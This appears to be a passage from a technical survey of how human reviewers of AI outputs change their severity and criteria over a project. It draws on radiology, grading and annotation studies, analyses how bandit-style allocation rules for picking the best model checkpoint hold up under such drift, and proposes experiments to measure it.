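Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first formula measures how well the person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The second measures how much evidence the person wants before raising an alarm. The Norwegian figures give:

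| Position in the session | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The radiologists' ability to tell the cases apart hardly changed, but they required more evidence before recalling a woman. The English data fit this pattern too. Cancer detection may have fallen less among the English experts because they were already recalling women with very faint signs, so few of the least suspicious cases they stopped recalling were cancers.

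Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use an existing model of visual search to explain the shift. In this model, the reader looks for suspicious spots, compares each one with a threshold, and stops when further searching no longer seems worthwhile. After many normal cases in a row, the reader expects the next one to be normal, so the threshold rises and the search gets shorter. In Norway, faster reading accounted for only about 17% of the change in cancers found. The model fits the data, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that other explanations are possible.

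Such a shift changes the gap between pass rates as well as the rates themselves. In the running example, the two best checkpoints pass 80% and 70% of the time. Suppose the reviewers' impressions of each checkpoint's outputs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the reviewers become more lenient by half a standard deviation, the pass rates rise to 91% and 85%, and if they become stricter by the same amount, the rates fall to 63% and 51%. The gap is 6 points when they are lenient and 12 when they are strict, even though they can tell good outputs from bad equally well in all three cases.

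### Laboratory sessions

Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) had earlier looked for the same changes in tests where about half the cases were abnormal, compared with about 1% in real screening. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, they re-analysed six published studies of radiology readers, combined into five data sets. The table shows the change in performance from the beginning of a session to the end, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in accuracy.

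| Cases in one session | Abnormal cases recognised | Normal cases recognised | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15* | +8* | −16% |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | +7 | −23% |
| 60 X-rays for fractures | −1 | +27* | −18% |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 | not recorded |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 | −9% |

Readers sped up in every study that recorded times, but their accuracy changed in different ways. In the shortest sessions they got better at recognising both normal and abnormal cases, which a shift in threshold alone cannot explain. They may have been warming up. Over 100 CT scans they missed far more abnormal cases and barely improved on normal ones, so they were telling the two apart less well. The CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, whereas the English experts could look at each mammogram for as long as they liked and take breaks when they wanted. People who review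 AI outputs can usually do the same, so they may be less likely to lose accuracy as the CT readers did.

None of the six studies was designed to measure change within a session. In the fracture study, for example, readers saw 30 easier cases followed by 30 harder ones, so the re-analysis had to adjust for difficulty. The re-analysis did not correct for the number of statistical tests.

Reviewers' expectations may explain part of the change. In baggage-screening experiments, people missed a larger share of dangerous items when those items were rarer, and they also raised fewer false alarms. Short bursts with many dangerous items eliminated the extra misses. Dropping the weakest candidates early in a review project also makes faults rarer, so reviewers could start to overlook the ones that remain.

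### Holding back at the start

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, describe a different change, which affects the first few items most. A judge starting a series doesn't yet know how good or bad the items will get. Giving the first good item top marks leaves no room for a better one, and failing the first bad item requires failing every similar one later. Judges therefore stay near the middle until they know the range. Unkelbach and Memmert call this learning process calibration. The judges' early caution implies that good items near the start score too low and bad ones too high.

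In one experiment, referees from the German Football Association watched ten fouls, which experts had chosen so that a yellow card, the official warning for a serious foul, would be right about half the time. Referees who saw the fouls in match order gave a card for 36.4% of them, while those who judged each foul separately, in random order, gave one for 47.3%. In real matches too, referees in Germany's top league gave far fewer cards in the first 15 minutes than later, though the play may also be calmer then.

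Two more experiments used recordings of university oral examinations, with students and professors as judges. A good performance never received an A when it came first in a series of six, but received one 11.5% of the time when it came fifth. Poor performances received an F in 22.4% of cases when they came first and 30.6% when they came fifth. The professors showed the same pattern as the students despite their greater experience.

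A rival explanation, decision by sampling, is that people judge an item by ranking it against others they can recall. It doesn't require referees to have a motive for holding back. At the start of a match, a referee can compare a new foul only with fouls remembered from earlier matches. Some of those were terrible, so the new one seems mild. Later, the referee compares fouls with others in the same match, which cover a narrower range, so the same foul looks worse.

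To separate the two explanations, researchers asked judges to rate one gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Half of the judges expected to rate only that performance, and 57.2% of them chose "bad" or "good". The others expected to rate eight performances, and 25% of them chose "bad" or "good". Neither group had seen any earlier performances, so the difference must come from what they expected. Unkelbach and Memmert call this evidence "suggestive" and accept that other mechanisms may also contribute. Zorn and Unkelbach (2023) examine another possible mechanism, contrast, in *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?*

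Calibration would matter most to a team that uses graded scores and reviews its candidates one after another. If reviewers' early scores on a five-point scale are half as far from the middle score, 3, as their later scores would be, a candidate that deserves an average of 4.2 gets 3.6 when it is reviewed first. A later candidate that deserves 4.0 gets 4.0 and ranks above it. Pass/fail marks have no middle score, so the prediction is less clear. If reviewers see a fail as the drastic verdict, as referees seem to see a card, they will be too lenient at the start.

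Unkelbach and Memmert suggest that judges give no scores until the end of the series. This worked in a preliminary experiment, but nobody can remember 200 outputs well enough. The preliminary reading that the fourth view recommends should also help, because reviewers then know the range before any score counts. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, since a reviewer might treat each day's work as a new series.

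### Harsher marks later on

The largest study of graders found that they became stricter as they worked. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed marks from a large US public university that uses Canvas, a system for handing in and marking coursework. Teachers gave lower scores and more negative, less polite comments to the assignments they graded later. The difference in scores was about 3 to 4 points out of 100, according to Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading*.

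Canvas sorts students by surname by default, but a few teachers graded from Z to A. KQED reports that in their classes, students at the beginning of the alphabet got the lower marks. This is strong evidence that position in the queue caused the difference, rather than something else about the students that is linked to their surnames.

It is harder to tell whether the late marks were worse or just stricter. Teachers might get better at finding mistakes as they go, which would make the lower marks more accurate. According to ScienceAlert's *your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*, the researchers rejected this explanation because students were more likely to dispute the late marks and the comments had become ruder. The disputes are weak evidence, since students may challenge a low mark whether or not it is fair. The ruder comments point more clearly to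 tiredness or irritation.

Screening experts flagged fewer problems as they went on, while teachers marked more severely. A review team therefore can't assume that its reviewers will change in a particular direction and apply a standard correction.

### Text annotation in 2026

Labelling text resembles reviewing AI outputs more than reading X-rays does. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth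 batch.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the students were labelling on "autopilot". But if the labels came in random order, in the proportions of the final data set, the average run would be about 1.6. A moderate change in the mix of tweets could produce the later figures, so the runs alone are weak evidence of inattention.

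Speed did not predict which tweets the students disagreed about. The best predictor was the time between the first student's label and the last one's:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time are in a similar state and read borderline cases in the same way. The students may also have sat together and talked. They were supposed to work independently, but for a quarter of the tweets all three labels arrived within a minute and were almost always identical. The long delays came mostly in the later batches, when tests and deadlines were approaching, so the study can't separate the effects of delay, tiredness and a busy term. We also can't tell from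 falling agreement whose standard moved, or in which direction.

Hidden repeats show more directly whether reviewers change as they work. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of annoying phrases, most repeated labels stayed the same, and very few changed to or from "annoying". One annotator made three such changes in one direction and four in the other, and the second made two, both in the same direction. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between the two batches, labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch, so the change seems to have happened between sessions and not through tiredness during them. Over the whole series, the rise fell just short of statistical significance.

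The first annotator felt more and more annoyed by the phrase, but their labels in the main set show no overall trend. But in a later session, the same person called 17.9% of phrases from 2026 papers annoying, compared with 11.5% before. Reviewers may therefore misjudge whether they are drifting, and a check within one period of work can miss a change that appears in the next.

The paper also cites a 2018 finding by Levari and colleagues that when examples of a category become rare, people widen the category to include cases they would once have left out. Warnings and incentives did not prevent this. If faults become rarer during a project, this finding predicts the opposite of the baggage experiments. Reviewers searching for hidden errors might miss a larger share of them, while reviewers judging something like tone might start objecting to smaller lapses.

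### Reviewers of AI outputs

The closest evidence comes from a firm that uses an AI agent to conduct job interviews by video. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed the scores that three reviewers, using a fixed rubric, gave to 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026. Reviewer B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below reviewer A's in the same batches. The date of an interview explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the date and the reviewer together explained 16.2%.

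Reviewer B was stricter than A on only some parts of the rubric. The two differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video had frozen. B reported critical failures less often, in 2.0% of interviews compared with 5.0% for A. Subtracting one number from all of B's scores would therefore correct them on some parts of the rubric and distort them on others.

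B joined in May, just as the agent seemed to be improving, and B's lower scores hid the improvement. The raw average stayed almost flat from March to August, but after adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

Zhang and Esposito also checked whether the difference between reviewers A and B stayed the same. Over nine batches it varied between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations, which is more than chance would explain, but it showed no trend. The reviewers therefore did not steadily drift apart, though they could have drifted together. If both became more lenient over the summer, the scores would look the same as if the agent had improved, and the firm was changing the agent during those months. Zhang and Esposito have to assume that this did not happen. Interview-related complaints fell relative to complaints about technical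 problems, which gives them some independent support.

Reviewers of AI outputs clearly differ in harshness, and the difference between two reviewers can change from one fortnight to the next. Based on evidence from radiology, grading and annotation, it is reasonable to guess that each reviewer's own standard shifts over a long project. It is a further guess that reviewers get better at spotting faults as they work. The EvalGen participants changed what they looked for, but nobody measured whether they caught more faults.

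The missing measurement would track human reviewers while the AI stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a method for automated judges, in which the judge periodically rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items. Because the items never change, any change in their scores must come from the judge. Human reviewers would remember the items, so they would need new outputs each time, all from one frozen checkpoint and placed at random points in their work. If the team planted faults in some of these outputs, it could calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates for early and late reviews, and so distinguish a shift in the reviewers' threshold from a change in their skill.

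Hidden repeats use less of the review budget, but teams usually include too few. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* included eight repeats among 160 pairs, which is enough to roughly estimate one annotator's consistency but not to detect drift. Even with 80 repeats, if a fifth of pass/fail marks change at random, the measured shift in the pass rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the team could easily miss a real shift of 5 points.

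The full measurement also takes many reviews. The team needs about 168 reviews of the frozen checkpoint early in the project and as many again at the end for a 10-point change in a pass rate of about 70% to be twice its standard error. Together, these are more than a third of the 960 reviews in the running example. A team choosing one checkpoint can hardly spare that many, but a company that reviews new checkpoints every month could take them from the budgets of several projects and use the same estimate of drift in all of them.

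## Which allocation rules survive a reviewer who learns

Two rules can give a checkpoint the same number of reviews but schedule them weeks apart. When reviewers change as they work, the timing affects the scores. Each score is a sum of four parts:

score = true mean + common shift + candidate's own shift + noise

The true mean is the average score a candidate would get from reviewers who have finished learning, so it stays the same throughout. The other three parts can change:

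- In severity drift, reviewers become harsher or more lenient towards everything, so the common shift changes.
- Reviewers may become more consistent, so the noise shrinks.
- In criteria drift, reviewers start looking for something new, which moves some candidates up or down relative to the others.
- Reviewers may get used to one candidate, so its own shift depends on how many of its outputs they have read.

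### Severity drift

For any two checkpoints, A and B:

average of A − average of B = true gap + (average common shift during A's reviews − average common shift during B's reviews) + noise

Suppose reviewers work in blocks, each containing one output from every remaining checkpoint in a freshly shuffled order. A and B then have exactly one review in each block. If the common shift is constant within a block, the part in brackets is zero, however much the shift changes between blocks. Under an elimination method, the remaining checkpoints have all appeared in every block so far, so severity drift cancels between them at every cut.

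In the running example, suppose leniency rises steadily by 10 percentage points over the 960 reviews. It rises by less than 0.2 points within each block of 16, and shuffling within the block turns that rise into noise. After 60 blocks, the drift typically creates a false gap of about 0.01 points between two checkpoints, compared with about 0.5 points if the team shuffled all 960 outputs together without blocks.

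Giving each checkpoint the same number of reviews does not prevent learning from biasing the comparison if reviewers finish one checkpoint before starting the next. The last checkpoint's reviews then come 900 reviews after the first one's, which creates a false gap of 900/960 × 10, or about 9 points. If the 80% checkpoint comes first and the 70% one last, the team ranks them wrongly 47% of the time. If reviewers cover one checkpoint in the first half of the project and the other in the second, the false gap is 5 points and the team ranks them wrongly about one time in four.

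Adaptive methods create such imbalances by design. Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Identifying the Best Arm in the Presence of Global Environment Shifts*, divide a project into periods and derive the size of the error:

false gap = sum over all periods of shift × (share of A's reviews in that period − share of B's reviews in that period)

For example, if A gets three quarters of its reviews in the more lenient half of the project and B gets one quarter of its own there, A gains 2.5 points.

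In their main simulation of existing methods, five candidates were spaced 0.5 apart, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the common shift jumped to a new value between 0 and 20 every 2 to 50 reviews. As the budget grew, error fell much more slowly with the adaptive methods than with taking the candidates in turn, even for P1, which was designed for changing scores. Successive Rejects did slightly worse than taking turns. An elimination method that requires strong evidence before each cut did best, but a team with a fixed budget would have to tune it. The shifts were up to 40 times the gap between neighbouring candidates, so reviewers whose leniency moves by 10 points would cause much less error.

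Srisawad and colleagues also show how to correct for the shifts afterwards, with a regression that estimates one shift per period and one mean per candidate. This works only if shared periods link all the candidates. If a team reviews checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 on Monday and 4 and 5 on Tuesday, there is no way to calculate whether 4 is better than 1. If the team also reviews checkpoint 3 on Tuesday, the regression can use it to compare 1 and 4. Their adaptive method, LinLUCB, uses these corrected estimates and beat taking turns in all the configurations reported. LinLUCB needs the time of each shift as input, so a review team would have to treat each reviewer's day as a separate period, which only approximates a gradual drift.

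No correction can replace reviews that the team never collected. Fiez and colleagues give the most precise way to combine daily comparisons when each day shifts both options' scores equally. Each day's difference gets a weight of 1/(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B), where *n*A and *n*B are that day's numbers of reviews. In the earlier example with two prompts, the team reviewed 50 outputs from each on Monday, then 90 from A and 10 from B on Tuesday. The corrected gap is five points, which is accurate, but the weights are 25 and 9, for a total of 34. An even division on both days would have given a total of 50, so the estimate from these 200 reviews is only as precise as one from 136 evenly divided reviews.

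*Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues, 2026) studies the worst case, where the gaps between candidates are fixed but an adversary can choose a new common shift before every review. Here too, a predictable order lets the adversary hide the best candidate, however many reviews the team collects. A random order prevents this, but the shifts then add noise. The number of reviews needed for a given confidence grows with σ² + *U*², where σ² is the noise variance and *U* is the largest absolute value the means can take.

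Zierahn and colleagues also show that Track-and-Stop, Garivier and Kaufmann's method for fixed confidence, fails under these shifts. Its risk of error can exceed the chosen limit if it ignores them, and it never stops if it allows for arbitrary shifts. Even without an adversary, a fixed review order can coincide with reviewers' habits, for example if checkpoint 16 always comes just before lunch.

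In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the phrases came in random order, and one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between the two batches. But the "stance gap", one of the differences between groups of phrases, did not change significantly. A test like this could miss a moderate change, but the authors reasonably conclude that drift affects comparisons less than absolute rates.

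For pass/fail marks, the cancellation is only approximate. When reviewers change their threshold for a pass, they change both checkpoints' pass rates and the gap between them. This doesn't reverse the checkpoints' order if their outputs vary equally in quality, but it makes some blocks more informative than others.

### A simulated week

Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, tested several rules on scores that changed from day to day. In their simulation, a retailer tests prices for a week, with 100 observations a day, to find the one with the highest average profit over all seven days. Profit depends on the price (standard deviation 0.5), the day (1.0), the particular combination of the two (0.8), and noise. Profit therefore varies more with the day than with the price.

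When the days were shuffled together, all five rules found a good price. When the days came in their normal order, three still did:

- taking the prices in turn
- taking turns, but dropping a price once its probability of being the best became very small
- deconfounded Thompson sampling.

Ordinary Thompson sampling tests each option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. It treats differences between days as random noise, so a price can look good only because it was tested on a good day. Qin and Russo's deconfounded version has separate terms for the price, the day and their combination. If all prices do well on Saturday, it attributes the good results to the day. It also allows for the days it hasn't seen yet, so good results on Sunday and Monday aren't enough to conclude that a price is the best.

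Ordinary Thompson sampling failed, and so did a deconfounded version of the upper-confidence-bound approach that UCB-E uses. All five rules chose the final price with the same correct calculation, so these two failed because of the data they collected. A case with two options and two days shows why upper confidence bounds can fail. Testing on the first day can't reveal how an option will perform on the second, so the option that starts with more uncertainty can keep the higher index all day, however often the team tests it. The other option may then get no tests that day, and the team can't make up for this later.

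Deconfounded Thompson sampling's main advantage over taking turns was that it lost less profit during the week. That doesn't help a review team, which cares only about its final choice. Qin and Russo suggest a "top-two" variant for users with that priority. When there is a 95% probability that the current leader is best, the ordinary version gives the leader 95% of the tests, while the variant gives more tests to the leader's strongest challengers.

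The elimination rule's success doesn't carry over to Sequential Halving or Successive Rejects, because they drop options on a fixed timetable. Qin and Russo's rule dropped a price only when the evidence was strong enough, after accounting for how much prices could change from day to day. If the team in the running example spread its 960 reviews over seven days, the H1-balanced timetable would drop the first checkpoint on the second day, whatever the reviewers had learned by then.

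### Falling noise

*Fixed-Confidence Best Arm Identification with Decreasing Variance* (Roychowdhury, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) considers reviewers who judge products more accurately the more they use them. Each product's true mean score stays fixed, and the variance of a score at time *t* is σ²/*t*. Elapsed time and the number of scores collected both add to a total that the team tries to keep low. If the team knows the gap between the two best products, it can wait and then collect all its scores in one stretch. If it doesn't, it can collect scores at regular intervals, drop products that fall behind, and weight each score in proportion to *t*. In simulations, both methods had lower totals than standard ones.

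Waiting makes sense in that setting because people keep using the products whether or not anyone asks them for a score. But people who review AI outputs improve mainly by reviewing, so gaining experience uses up part of the budget.

Weighting later scores more heavily requires no extra reviews, but the benefit may be small. Suppose the standard deviation of graded scores falls from 20 points in the first half of a project to 14 in the second. With the best weights, 60 reviews give about the same precision as 68 unweighted ones. Severity drift still cancels if all scores in a block get the same weight.

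With pass/fail marks, early mistakes shrink the measured gaps between checkpoints. If reviewers give the wrong mark 20% of the time, a true pass rate of 80% becomes 68%, 70% becomes 62%, and 50% stays at 50%. The order is still correct, but a 30-point gap shrinks to 18. Under Sequential Halving, this raises the chance of dropping the best checkpoint in the first round from just under 1% to over 9%. Elimination can therefore suffer even when learning does not favour any candidate, because it makes its first cuts when the marks are least reliable.

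### Criteria drift

In Qin and Russo's simulation, the retailer wants the best average over the week. A review team whose criteria are developing wants to judge by the opinion it will hold at the end rather than an average of its early and late opinions, and novice reviews may be a poor guide to that final opinion. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define the best candidate by its total over all steps, and note that an adversary makes it impossible to predict which candidate will score best at the next step. Their guarantee for random picks therefore doesn't help if the early standard was wrong. A team has to assume that its reviewers' criteria eventually settle, at least for the comparison.

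Suppose the best checkpoint often replies that a source doesn't contain the answer, while the others make something up. For the first 240 reviews, reviewers find these replies unhelpful and pass the best checkpoint only 40% of the time, so it ranks last, behind the runner-up at 70% and the other fourteen at 50%. Then they start checking the sources, and the best checkpoint's pass rate rises to its true value of 80%.

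Sequential Halving makes its first cut after 240 reviews, when all the marks come from novices, and drops the best checkpoint almost 80% of the time. A dropped checkpoint cannot return, however good the reviewers become. The table shows how soon each timetable makes its cuts.

| | H1-balanced | Sequential Halving | Successive Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews before the first checkpoint is dropped | 160 | 240 | 336 |
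| Reviews before half the field is gone | 273 | 240 | 517 |
| Reviews before only two are left | 609 | 720 | 842 |

Khair and Komiyama's timetable for stable scores is the first to drop a checkpoint, but it drops only one at a time. Its first cut removes the best checkpoint about 17% of the time, and five more cuts with broadly similar risks follow before the reviewers change their criteria. Successive Rejects makes its first cut at review 336, when each checkpoint has 15 novice marks and 6 experienced ones. The best checkpoint then averages about 51% and has about a 4% chance of being dropped. That risk shrinks as experienced marks accumulate.

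The even split keeps every checkpoint, but its final averages are still wrong. With 15 novice marks and 45 experienced ones, the best checkpoint and the runner-up both average 70%, so the team has a 50% chance of ranking them wrongly. If the team leaves out each checkpoint's first 15 marks, the best checkpoint leads by 10 points again, and that chance falls to 13.5%. A team that uses elimination can't fix its ranking this way once it has dropped the best checkpoint.

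In the later rounds, ranking checkpoints only on scores from the current round can keep reviewers' early misjudgments out of the ranking. In the earlier example of invented quotations, the runner-up's pass rate falls from 85% to 70% once reviewers check quotations, while the best checkpoint's stays at 80%. Both are likely to reach the final round of Sequential Halving, where the team can rank them on all 225 marks each has received, on the 120 from the final round, or on only the marks given after reviewers started checking quotations.

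| Reviewers start checking | Error using all marks | Error using final-round marks | Error using marks since the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| After round 2 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| After round 3 | 22% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

If reviewers learn early, discarding all the old marks does more harm than good, because reviewers made only a small share of them as novices. If they notice the problem just before the final, however, collecting fresh marks prevents a serious error. The team usually does best by recording when it changed its rubric and discarding only the marks made before that date.

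### Familiarity with one candidate

Some outputs get better marks as reviewers get used to them. For example, a reviewer may find a terse style rude at first but efficient after a hundred examples. The closest mathematical model is the rising bandit, in which a candidate's average score increases each time the team tests it.

*Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this model to choose between machine-learning algorithms while tuning their settings. Each test is another round of tuning, which improves the algorithm's best result by less and less. The latest gain therefore limits how far the algorithm can still rise. Suppose one reaches 60% accuracy, gained 0.1 percentage points in its last round, and has 100 rounds left. It can't finish above 70%, so the team can drop it if another algorithm has already reached 70%. Under this rule, the team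 drops a slow starter only when it can no longer overtake the leader.

Li and colleagues assume there is no noise. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2024), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, add noise and a fixed budget, and propose two methods:

- R-SR uses the timetable of Successive Rejects but ranks candidates on their most recent scores only. In the experiments, these were the latest quarter of each candidate's scores.
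- R-UCBE extends each candidate's recent growth in a straight line to the end of the budget, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and tests the candidate with the highest result.

The guarantees hold only if each candidate's mean never falls, its gains never grow, and its mean depends only on how often the team has tested that candidate. The budget must also be large enough. Mussi and colleagues prove that if it is too small, any method can do no better than guessing on some problems, because a candidate that improves slowly at first may still overtake the leader.

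In one simulation with five candidates, the eventual winner took the lead only when the budget exceeded 185 tests. R-UCBE identified it consistently with budgets slightly larger than that, while R-SR needed more than 1,000 tests to get its error below 5%. Both did much better than standard methods, including the original Successive Rejects.

The noise in that simulation had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with about 0.46 for a pass/fail mark at a pass rate of 70%. After 60 such marks, R-UCBE would estimate a candidate's growth by comparing its latest 15 marks with the 15 before. When that growth is projected over 900 more reviews, the typical error is about 10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large for R-UCBE to be useful to a review team with pass/fail marks.

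R-SR is workable, but it discards useful marks if familiarity doesn't matter. In the running example, each finalist has 164 marks, and R-SR would use only the latest 41. The chance of ranking the two finalists wrongly would rise from 1.8% to about 15%.

The analogy with rising bandits is also incomplete, because tuning improves an algorithm, while reading a checkpoint's outputs changes only the reader. Familiarity can also lower the marks, as when reviewers tire of a phrase that appears in every answer. Practice on one checkpoint also affects how they read the others. Whether the later marks are better depends on how often each person will use the model. A settled opinion matters more than a first impression if people will use it every day, but the first impression is closer to what the team wants to know if most will use it once.

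In either case, comparisons are fair only between candidates that reviewers know equally well. Suppose every 100 reviews of a checkpoint add one point to the marks it gets. If UCB-E gives 600 reviews to one checkpoint and 94 to another, the first gains a false advantage of about 2.5 points on average. Its higher marks then lead UCB-E to give it even more reviews. The even split and elimination avoid this by comparing candidates with equal numbers of reviews, provided that reviewers start out equally unfamiliar with all of them. That isn't the case when a team compares new checkpoints with one its reviewers have marked for months.

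### What the remedies cost

Shuffled blocks require no extra reviews, but outputs from all the remaining candidates must be ready at the same time. Each reviewer should have their own blocks, because reviewers drift separately. Blocks remove most of the effect of severity drift, but they don't correct for criteria that reviewers haven't yet discovered.

The table shows how other remedies would affect the best checkpoint in the example where, after 240 reviews, reviewers learn to check sources. All of these remedies use Sequential Halving. For the re-review of discards, the last column includes the chance that the checkpoint returns after being dropped.

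| Remedy | Reviews it takes | Chance that the best checkpoint stays in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21% |
| Practice batch, with the marks discarded | 240 | 98% |
| First cut after 30 marks each, ranked on the last 15 | 240 | 99% |
| Ten new marks for each of the eight discards, with the best one returning | 80 | 77% |

A practice batch of 240 reviews leaves 720 for the comparison. If the reviewers had nothing to learn, this smaller comparison would raise the risk of losing the best checkpoint in the first round from about 1% to 2%, and the risk of error in the final from 0.7% to 1.7%. Both increases are small compared with an 80% chance of losing the best checkpoint. The read-then-grade batch from the fourth view would serve the same purpose with 192 reviews. But nobody has measured how long reviewers of AI outputs take to settle, and a practice batch that ends too soon gives only part of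 this protection.

Delaying the first cut takes as many reviews as a practice batch, but it lets the team wait to decide whether to use the early marks until it knows when the rubric last changed. The team should make that decision without seeing which candidate benefits.

Re-reviewing discarded checkpoints is a useful backup if reviewers discover an important failure after a cut. A returning checkpoint's old marks reflect the old standard, so the team can compare it fairly with the others only on marks from the same period. With only ten new marks per checkpoint, the best one ranks first only about 71% of the time when it is among the discards.

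Teams can also measure drift with anchor items, such as outputs from a frozen checkpoint. With shuffled blocks, anchors add nothing to the ranking of the survivors, because severity drift already cancels. They are useful for linking candidates reviewed at different times, such as this month's checkpoints and last month's. If the anchor gets 60 reviews in each month, it adds 120 reviews and doubles the variance of the comparison. A candidate that is still being reviewed can provide the same link without extra reviews. Anchors can also miss criteria drift. For example, if they contain no quotations, their scores won't change when reviewers start checking quotations.

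### An experiment with live reviewers

The studies of allocation rules described here used simulated or stored scores, so they can't show which rule works best with reviewers who are learning. The most direct test would be to run each rule with separate teams, but this would take a very large number of reviews. Distinguishing an error probability of 10% from one of 2% with 80% power would require about 137 teams per rule. At 960 reviews per team, that is more than 130,000 reviews per rule.

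A cheaper design would collect one large set of marks and replay every rule on it:

1. Make 16 candidates by inserting known types of error into one model's outputs at known rates, so that the true order does not depend on the reviewers.
2. Recruit 96 people who have never done this kind of reviewing. Each marks ten outputs from every candidate, in ten shuffled blocks of 16.
3. Treat a simulated project as the work of six reviewers, who together give 96 marks per block.
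4. When a rule asks for a mark, draw one for that candidate from the same block. A request late in the project then gets the mark of someone with as much experience as a real reviewer would have at that point.
5. Repeat this thousands of times for each rule, and compare how often it picks the best candidate and how much quality it loses when it doesn't.

Testing all the rules this way takes 15,360 reviews in total. The set is large enough to replay even an adaptive method that gives a whole block to one candidate. This replay preserves the order in which reviewers learned, unlike the replays by Losada and colleagues, which shuffled the answers. The inserted errors would also make it possible to distinguish changes in reviewers' skill from changes in their strictness.

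The replay can't show how a rule changes the reviewers, because everyone in it keeps reading weak outputs to the end. A second, smaller experiment could test this with 40 reviewers. All of them would first mark 60 outputs from the two best candidates, mixed with outputs from the rest. Half would then keep reading outputs from all 16 candidates, while the other half read outputs from only the best two. Finally, everyone would mark 60 new outputs from the best two.

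Comparing each reviewer's later marks with their earlier ones removes stable differences in harshness. With 4,800 marks on the two best candidates, plus the other reading, a difference of 5 points between the groups would be about twice its standard error. If the reviewers who saw only good outputs became harsher, final-round marks would not be comparable with earlier ones, and a team using elimination would have more reason to rank its finalists on fresh scores.
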